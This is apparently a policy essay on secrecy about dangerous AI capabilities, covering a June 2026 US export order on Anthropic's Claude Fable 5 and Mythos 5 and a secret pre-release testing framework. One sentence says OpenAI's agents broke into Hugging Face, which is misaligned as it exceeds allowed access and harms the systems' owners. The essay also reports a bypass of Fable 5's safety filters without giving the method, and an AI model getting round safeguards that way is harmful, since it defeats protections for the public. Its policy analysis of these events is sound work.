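Governments face a similar choice about the flaws they hold. Trey Herr told CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his team found, agencies should keep fewer flaws secret or review them more aggressively. By the same reasoning, a government that asks an AI company to keep a capability quiet should be able to say what defenders will do in the meantime and when it will review the decision.

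### Telling defenders first

Someone who finds a software flaw usually has only one maker to tell, but an AI capability may affect thousands of programs and organisations, and the company that discovers it may not know who they all are. O'Brien and colleagues proposed a government office, which they call a coordinator, that would pass on the warning.

Someone also has to be responsible for acting on each report. O'Brien and colleagues found that no agency clearly owned some of the risks, especially new ones such as deception by AI systems. They proposed working groups of agencies, each with a designated leader, and a shared way of ranking reports by urgency. Without such a ranking, companies might report everything to avoid liability, and agencies could miss the serious cases. Other companies might report too little if they doubted the law would protect them.

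In one hypothetical example, a developer finds a cyber capability before releasing a model. The government and the developer then use the model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure while the public is still unaware of the capability. Companies that rent out computing power could also help by improving their security and keeping records of who uses their computers. In a second example, governments track the progress of an openly available biological design tool and gradually develop countermeasures.

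O'Brien and colleagues would start with the most advanced models, but they expect less advanced ones to catch up, partly through better scaffolding. The coordinator would then need reports from a growing number of finders. CSIS suggests a new cybersecurity clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE as one template for connecting AI-assisted discovery with repair.

A coordinator would also have to decide how long everyone should keep quiet. Software researchers usually give a maker about 90 days to fix a flaw, but that could be too long for a capability that competitors may reach in a month. Herr and colleagues recommend that companies repair flaws sooner when others are likely to find them quickly, and a coordinator could set its deadlines the same way. It could also count duplicate reports, as Herr and colleagues did. If a second company reported Lindgate's capability after three weeks, the coordinator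 would know that secrecy was no longer delaying others much and could warn the remaining software makers at once.

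## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic chose to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep the models that followed, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals worldwide, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order was the first time the department had used an export control to restrict access to an AI model. The department withdrew it on 30 June.

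### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had filters against dangerous cybersecurity work. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, only to a few partners in its cyber-defence project. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

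The government changed its mind after learning of a reported way around Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers at another company had found it, and Anthropic disputed how serious it was.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required the company, until further notice, to get an individual licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report, quotes this requirement and reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

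The order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The export rules treat people as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents. A German engineer with a green card could therefore keep working on the models, but a German colleague on a temporary visa could not.

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented an Anthropic customer against the government. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could probably have blocked internet addresses in Canada that evening, but that would not have distinguished a Canadian in Seattle from her American colleague. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users and left its older ones running.

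Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

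Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it was the version with more safeguards. That makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model. They knew the organisations on the list, but with Fable 5 they had to rely on filters to stop any member of the public from using the same capabilities.

On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in return to tell the government about any malicious use it saw, to search for security problems and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

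Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) publicly promised more than that, offering government evaluators early access to the company's most advanced models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but blocked more harmless programming requests too. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, after three days on sale and a shutdown about six times as long.

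### A private letter and two clauses

Most export controls appear in public lists. With an "is informed" letter, BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for something the lists do not cover. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from selling chips or chip-making equipment to particular buyers, often before it published a broader rule. The June 2026 order was new in that it covered all foreigners.

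Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to demand a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

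The second clause is an awkward basis for a worldwide ban because it concerns only a short list of countries, while the order also covered Canadians and Britons. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant. A defender could answer that the clause is about diversion, since a Chinese agent who wanted Fable 5 would probably use an account in a third country. But the agent could also borrow an American's account, which the order would have left open if Anthropic had been able to sort its users.

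Mayer Brown accepts that public information about the models gave officials some reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

### Is using a model an export?

When a programmer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, and only the answer crosses the border. BIS had treated such services as outside its rules for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that people abroad could use cloud software without an export taking place if they received no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology alone is not a "release", because nothing has been revealed.

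The House seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Members would have had little reason to pass the bill if they thought BIS already had that power.

Distillation gives the government a serious counterargument. A rival can send a model a very large number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Each answer reveals little, but together they can transfer part of what the weights contain, and Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Skilled people can sometimes work back from object code to source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as a deemed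 export. This reply works well for the accountant in Seattle but less well for the programmer in Toronto, because the deemed-export rule covers only people inside the country.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have meant to control, each of which would lead to a very different order.

The first is the weights, which fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive them, so controlling them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might be needed to fix the fault that worried the government. Lutnick's second letter let foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, dropping the part of the order with the strongest legal basis.

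Officials might instead have aimed at particular answers. Under a theory like the one Law Reform Institute researchers applied to military technology, an answer explaining how to attack a computer system might be controlled. The department would then have to say which controlled items the answers concerned, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick named none. The theory would also justify blocking only those answers, because export law doesn't control ordinary ones, such as a cover letter that Fable 5 shortens for someone in Toronto.

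The order restricted access to the running model. Rozenshtein thought the government would have to defend this as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop dangerous answers. He considered the legal authority plausible, more so than for the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. According to Tech Policy Press, the underlying difficulty is that Congress and BIS built the export rules around the transfer of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a model that anyone can call at any moment is a continuous service.

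### The publication exclusion and the 2025 rule on weights

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could plausibly have used the exclusion for published software to avoid the order, since the public was already using Fable 5. The argument looks weak because people could use the model, but nobody outside the company could obtain a copy and pass it on.

The exclusion protected what Anthropic had written about its models. If Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, received the same letter, it would have to cut off its foreign customers but could still post its score of 31 out of 50 on its website that night. The exclusion would probably also have protected Fable 5's weights if Anthropic had published them before 12 June, although publishing them would have been much riskier than selling access through filters.

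The government had made this trade-off openly once before, in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that put the weights of some AI models on the export control list for the first time. The rule exempted open-weight models because officials judged that the benefits of publishing weights were still greater than the risks. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation.

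| | January 2025 rule | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights | The models themselves, including use over the internet |
| Which models | Closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if stronger than the best open-weight model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Who could read it | Anyone | Anthropic, until journalists obtained copies |
| Reasons given | A published explanation | A risk of diversion to military intelligence, without details |
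| How it ended | A new administration dropped it | The same administration withdrew it after 18 days |

Even if the 2025 rule had survived, the programmer in Toronto could have kept using Fable 5, because the rule did not cover remote access. Training computation is also a crude measure of danger, and a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also catch models with no special hacking ability. But the rule let developers check in advance whether a model was above the threshold, which helped them plan in a way that is impossible when a company learns of a restriction only by letter. As a middle course, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use an existing temporary category for new technologies to publish the technical thresholds that concern it.

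### A lawsuit without a ruling

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The company, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, and some of its programmers live in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reported that Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, saying that the loss of Fable 5 threatened its existence because it could never recover the ground it lost to competitors. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, worried that officials could do the same to another developer such as OpenAI.

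Legion argued that the department had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also made the speech-related argument that Fable 5 and its answers count as "informational materials", which Congress has said presidents may not use emergency economic powers to block. That protection is in a different statute from the one Lutnick cited, so Legion would have needed to persuade the court that it was relevant.

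The court never ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped its claims soon after the government withdrew the order. The hydrogen-bomb case and Bernstein's encryption case ended in a similar way: the government yielded before a higher court could settle the main question. BIS can therefore send another company the same kind of letter, and that company's lawyers will have no ruling to rely on.

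### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions and requested answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence showed a risk of military-intelligence use, who had tested the model, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had measured them all against one standard. Another question was whether the department had followed the public-notice and interagency process that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires before officials control an emerging technology.

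Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, addressed the last point at a budget hearing in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about the military-intelligence regulation, but that does not clearly settle the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the Act's emerging-technology clause.

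Kessler denied that a phone call from another company's chief executive had prompted the order. He said the department had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, and that CAISI is the unit that makes such assessments. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both its original and its improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is Anthropic's own account, published on the day it got its model back. If CAISI did think so highly of the original safeguards, it would be useful to know what it told Lutnick before 12 June.

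The president's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

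### The officials' case

David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He thought the bypass could put a working cyber weapon in people's hands. By Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model and acted only after the company refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily.

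The scale of Anthropic's business supports this argument. The company protested that the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but an official who believes the safeguards have failed would see that as a reason to hurry, since anyone who learns how to bypass them can try it within minutes. Loveless, an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive on these grounds in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She describes the order as the conservative choice because it stops the transfer first and leaves the technical merits to be argued afterwards. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who oppose the order, concede in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that a model of this class could give a hostile actor real advantages against banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed.

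A more specific worry may have prompted the order. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported American concern that Anthropic had given a Mythos model to a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. The government has not confirmed that this was a reason for the order.

Judge Warren weighed the risks in much the same way in the hydrogen-bomb case. The reasoning is strongest for the first weekend, when officials could not yet know how far the bypass reached. It is weaker after 15 June, when engineers from Anthropic and the government were in the same building with the same evidence. Fable 5 stayed blocked for another two weeks. A Commerce spokesman cited those two weeks as a sign that the department had worked quickly, which was true by the standards of export licensing.

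### The critics' case

Critics first raised the order's effect on Anthropic's foreign staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that such a ban locks most engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. The smaller group on visas still matters to a company that has to repair a safeguard quickly. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to go home.

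The loss to defenders is better documented. By the end of the order's first weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, had asked the government to lift it. EFF repeated their argument that security teams were losing the best tools for finding flaws while attackers kept models that were nearly as good. R Street Institute quotes a researcher who reviewed the original findings and considered them ordinary questions for a defender to ask. She called the government's response an own goal. CEPA adds that the shutdown angered Europeans, who had no say in it. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, disagrees with the more dramatic European reactions because he thinks the order may have answered a legitimate security concern and was not a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at allies.

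The government hurt itself most by not explaining the order. The Trump administration had fought with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Other companies sold models with comparable cyber capabilities, and the government reportedly had no plans to control those. Just Security observed that the department could end speculation about its motives by publishing what the threat was and what would remove it. Officials may have acted in good faith on a real danger, but neither outsiders nor companies wondering whether they would be next could tell from what the government published.

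A few people blamed Anthropic. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. This is unfair to a developer that found and reported real flaws, but it identifies a drawback of reporting them, since a firm that discusses its model's dangers gives officials more to quote than one that says nothing.

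### Did the order drive users to other models?

On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, promoted its Fugu Ultra as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may well have been a response, but training a leading model takes much longer than a day, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before Lutnick wrote his letter.

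They also cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among its top models in 2026. That trend covers a year and a half, so it cannot show what happened in 18 days of June. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, so they may not be typical.

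CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues from experience that overly strict controls encourage buyers to look for alternatives and other countries to develop them. Encryption in the 1990s is a fair example. But for the Anthropic order this is a prediction; nobody has measured the effect, and the critics offer no figures. A proper test would compare weekly use of Fable 5 and its rivals before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July, and count how many customers came back.

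The published evidence does not show that the order diverted users to Chinese models or to any others. During the 18 days Fable 5 was unavailable, many of its customers probably used Anthropic's older models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were still on sale. Any lasting effect may appear more slowly, when customers such as a bank in Frankfurt sign new contracts and can choose an open-weight model that is some months behind the best closed ones but that officials in Washington cannot switch off.

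### The order and the six conditions

The government gained control of the models within hours, which it never managed with PGP in the 1990s, because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled and obeyed the law. State control, the first condition of workable secrecy, was met in practice, though on a legal theory that no court has examined. The government did not gain the same control over the finding that had caused the alarm. Anthropic announced the order on the evening it arrived, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. By acting so visibly, the department also alerted anyone interested that there might be a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

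Mythos 5 came closer than Fable 5 to meeting the second condition, that few people hold the secret and have a duty to keep it. Mythos 5's users were known organisations, while the public had been using Fable 5 for three days.

How hard it was for others to reproduce what the order protected depends on whether the government was guarding specific flaws or the ability to find and exploit them. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws described in the original report. If the order was meant to keep those flaws secret, it was pointless. But Anthropic also says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model. Officials who feared that a wider bypass would release that full ability had something worth protecting, at least until a competitor caught up.

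Lutnick could bind Anthropic in every country where it had customers, but he had no power over Z.ai. His letter also imposed the order "until further notice", with no end date or scheduled review, although OpenAI had matched one of Mythos Preview's best-known results in less than a month.

The sixth condition is that the public can reasonably do without the information, and the department's own actions indicated that it could not. When the department began to relax the order on 26 June, it started with organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, because they needed the model to find their own weaknesses.

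## The classified benchmark and the unpublished US testing framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to build a test of AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government new models early. He asked for only the test to be classified. By the end of October, the government was also refusing to release the scheme's rules and the names of the organisations that had early access to models.

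### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the test and the scheme.

Clause (a) calls for a "classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring them. Officials are to use this benchmark to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting several other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The clause does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that was already testing AI models.

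The order does not make clear whether the NSA director only sets the threshold or also decides which models cross it. The test covers only cyber skills, so a model that could help someone grow a virus but wrote poor attack code would fall outside it. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell anyone else.

Clause (b) describes the voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is "covered". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and it can work with officials to choose those partners. The release to partners may come well before the public release, and the order sets no limit on the time between them. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual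 property, which mostly protect the company.

Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authorising compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models. A company that skips the whole process does not violate the order. But the clause covers only section 3, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days later, so any company that hesitated to volunteer in August knew that officials could use other powers against it.

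Suppose Lindgate, the invented Seattle company, plans to start selling a new model on 1 November. It gives the government access on 15 September, and the NSA runs its classified tasks and tells Lindgate that the model is covered. On 15 October, 12 hospitals, banks and power companies start using the model to look for flaws in their own systems, and on 1 November Lindgate puts it on sale to everyone. The public would have seen the same 1 November launch if Lindgate had ignored the government, and the order does not require anyone to tell customers which happened.

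Secrecy makes sense for the benchmark itself for much the same reasons as it did for the tests of Claude on nuclear topics. If the tasks include flaws that nobody has fixed, publishing them would also put people at risk. Few critics of the order object to classifying the benchmark.

### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they put the order into effect. This account comes from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' copy of a Wall Street Journal report that relied on unnamed sources. In May, White House officials had also told CAISI to take down an announcement of its work with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

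CAISI kept testing models for the government. As a civilian unit, it had been able to share findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts told the Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tested, argued for giving CAISI more resources. A White House spokeswoman said the whole administration was working closely together.

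This did not require classification. The government can choose not to publish one of its own unclassified reports, and outsiders can then get it only through a leak or the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and requires agencies to release them unless an exemption applies.

### Rules for invited companies

The White House finished the framework on time. On 3 August an unnamed official, asked what it contained, replied that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which later opened a lawsuit over the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that officials would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it.

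The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before then, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, which left researchers and allied governments to guess at its contents.

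Some of the contents leaked. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) collects the press reports:

- A covered model is a closed one with advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk, though the framework apparently does not clearly define either part of that.
- Open models are exempt, and the framework does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the company's own employees would have restricted access to the model, which would sit in a high-security environment that logs every use.
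- Officials from several parts of the administration would do the reviewing.

The order gives the government access. If the third item is accurate, the framework would also deny access to many of the developer's engineers at a time when they would normally be looking for faults.

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that the companies that had read the rules were the big ones. Under clause (b), a small company can still ask the government whether its model is covered, but it has to show officials an unfinished model to find out. A larger rival may be able to work out the answer from the text. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling", according to Fortune (2026), and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.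 It is hard for a company to follow rules voluntarily if it hasn't read them. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the rules.

### Thirty records, sixty pages

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on 7 August. It asked for the text of the framework, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the scheme. It asked the same about GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the government set up in July under another section of the order. The National Cyber Director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

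The group sued on 1 September, arguing that speed mattered because new models were going through the secret review every few weeks. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that Arthur Rothrock, whose company Legion LegalTech had sued over the Fable 5 order, and Josh Becker, a California state senator, gave statements in support. Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to search for records by 15 September and release them by 30 September, with an index explaining anything they held back.

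On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes this as an agreement and reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. The administration refused in a letter and index dated 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

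| Records | Pages | Date | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. The government claimed it for the framework, contradicting the official who had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. He may have been wrong or thinking of only part of it, or officials may have classified it later. Executive Order 13526 lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and under the direction of a senior official.

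Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, in this case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Congress wrote that Act to encourage companies to share information about cyber threats with each other and the government. It fits material that companies submitted more easily than a procedure that officials wrote.

Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, such as a company's customer list. Exemption 5 covers internal deliberations, legal advice and communications with the president, so it suits a draft order that White House staff discussed with government lawyers. It suits the finished framework less well, because courts usually distinguish advice given before a decision from the rules an agency then applies.

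The draft order is also the only record the government cited for its legal authority. To find out which statute lets officials help pick a company's first customers, readers have to go back to the published order, which cites only the president's powers under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". A voluntary scheme may not need much more than that, in which case the government could have explained why in a paragraph.

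FOIA requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Protect Democracy had made this easier by saying it did not want the classified benchmark or its thresholds. An official could have blacked out any line that gave a threshold and released the rest of the page. The government says it could not separate any part of the 60 pages.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by 6 November. That day Trump replaced his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, with Stephen Miller, three days after voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, according to Law Street Media's *Who Doesn’t Like Stephen Miller?* Wiles had reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, according to horizonlaunchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* Her departure does not change the government's legal case. The election may matter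 more, because from January committees under new leadership can demand the seven pages, and they are allowed to read classified documents.

### How a customer list can become a state secret

According to the index, the trusted-partner records derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national-security purposes. Those lists began as private business information, which normally can't be classified because the government doesn't own or control it.

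Suppose Lindgate sends the National Cyber Director's office the names of 40 customers that want early access, and officials email back the 12 they approve. Lindgate still owns its list, but the government owns the email because officials wrote it. The email also contains new information about which customers the government trusts. An authorised official can classify the email if he can describe how disclosing that information would damage national security.

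The government probably can't classify the original list just because it holds it. Executive Order 13526 defines control as the authority of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it, and Lindgate, which originated the list, is not an agency. But officials who request a company's data usually work with it, and once they select from it or write a memo about it, they can classify what they produce.

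Likewise, the NSA's score for Lindgate's model would be a state secret, but Lindgate could still publish its own score for the same ability unless it had signed a nondisclosure agreement covering it.

There are sensible reasons to keep the partner lists closed. An attacker with the full list could see which hospitals lacked the best defensive tools, or could try to steal a login from the least careful organisation on it. But companies have already published part of this information. Anthropic named its launch partners for Claude Mythos Preview in April, before the order existed. The emails begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were clearing partners while they were still writing the rules.

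A company might come to welcome this kind of secrecy. If Lindgate gave officials an embarrassing result and they wrote a classified memo about it, journalists could not get the memo through FOIA. Outsiders would struggle to enforce the rule against classifying information to avoid embarrassment.

### The argument from democratic accountability

In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy argues that undisclosed rules disable the usual ways of holding officials to account. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, courts cannot review decisions they cannot identify, and a company that officials leave out cannot learn why. The underlying argument has four steps:

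1. Very large numbers of people use AI models or rely on software that the models can attack.
2. These people suffer the harm if a dangerous model goes on sale, or if officials block a useful one without good reason.
3. They cannot judge the companies or the officials without knowing the criteria and the results.
4. People who bear a risk are entitled to judge those who decide how much of it they will bear.

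The first step is clearly true, and it makes this case different from nuclear secrecy, where the public bears an enormous risk but doesn't use the product.

The second step is also hard to dispute, although the companies and the government bear some of the risk too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Mythos found flaws in classified government systems.

To illustrate the third step, suppose two models each succeed on 55 per cent of the NSA's tasks and the threshold for coverage is 50 per cent. Both should be covered, so if one company's model is covered and the other's goes straight on sale, someone has made a mistake or shown favouritism. Any reporter with the criteria and the results could spot this. With only the results, she would see equal scores treated differently but could not tell which decision broke the rule. With neither, she would know only that one product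 had arrived later than the other. Favouritism is not a far-fetched suspicion after the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic.

The third step is weaker when applied to companies. Developers publish safety reports on their models, some states require them to disclose their risk assessments, and UK AISI publishes many of its own test results. A patient reader can learn a fair amount about what GPT-5.5 can do from these sources. But none of them shows how American officials make decisions, so the main reason to publish the framework is that people need it to judge the government.

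Defenders of secrecy would question the fourth step, because democracies often let a few elected people judge secret programmes on everyone's behalf. Congressional intelligence committees read documents about spying that voters never see, and they could read the framework too. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but Protect Democracy alleged in September that Congress had not seen the rules either, and a closed briefing would not help a bank decide whether to trust a model.

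### What drug and car regulators publish

A Semafor journalist observes in the outlet's *View* column that nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to assess car safety. The comparison is more useful if the criteria, results and test items are considered separately.

| | New medicines | New cars | US framework for AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Public | Public | Withheld |
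| Results | Public for approved drugs, and recently for some refusals | Public crash ratings | No duty to publish |
| Test items | Trial designs mostly public, patients' records private | Public, including speeds and barriers | Classified |

Drug regulation has not always been as open as this suggests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally treated the letters that explain its refusals as confidential until July 2025, when it began publishing them, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*. For decades, people could read the standards but could not see many of the cases that failed to meet them. On 24 November the health department, which includes the FDA, opened a website with tens of thousands of its records. "We will earn the public's trust by opening our records", said the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Less than a month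 earlier, another part of the same administration had withheld all 60 pages on AI.

AI differs most in the bottom row. A carmaker that knows exactly how fast its car will hit the wall must still build one that protects the driver, but an AI test loses its value once developers have the answers. This difference does not explain why the top row should also be secret.

The Semafor column then doubts the comparison. It likens AI to aviation in the 1920s, decades before regulators knew how to make flying safe, and argues that the government may have little worth hiding because nobody can yet certify a model as safe. On this view, the framework is really meant to give the government a head start on what is coming. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* instead sees the purpose of testing as giving the public a second opinion on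 a company's claims.

Much of the disagreement about secrecy comes from disagreement about whether the tests are meant to give the government early warning or the public a second opinion. Early warning helps the government even if the results stay secret, but a second opinion can't reassure the public unless it is published. The text of the order supports the Semafor view more, since it provides for early access for the government and critical infrastructure and doesn't promise the public a verdict. However, if the tests are as immature as the column suggests, officials have more to gain from outside criticism of their methods than the FDA does.

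### Gaming, attackers and confidences

Defenders of secrecy can reply that companies would game a published test, as some carmakers have. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, crashed seven small sport-utility vehicles that already had good ratings for a particular collision on the driver's side. When it repeated the collision on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for a good rating. Some makers had strengthened the side that the published test measured. The institute could expose this because it had published the first results, and it went on to rate the passenger's side too.

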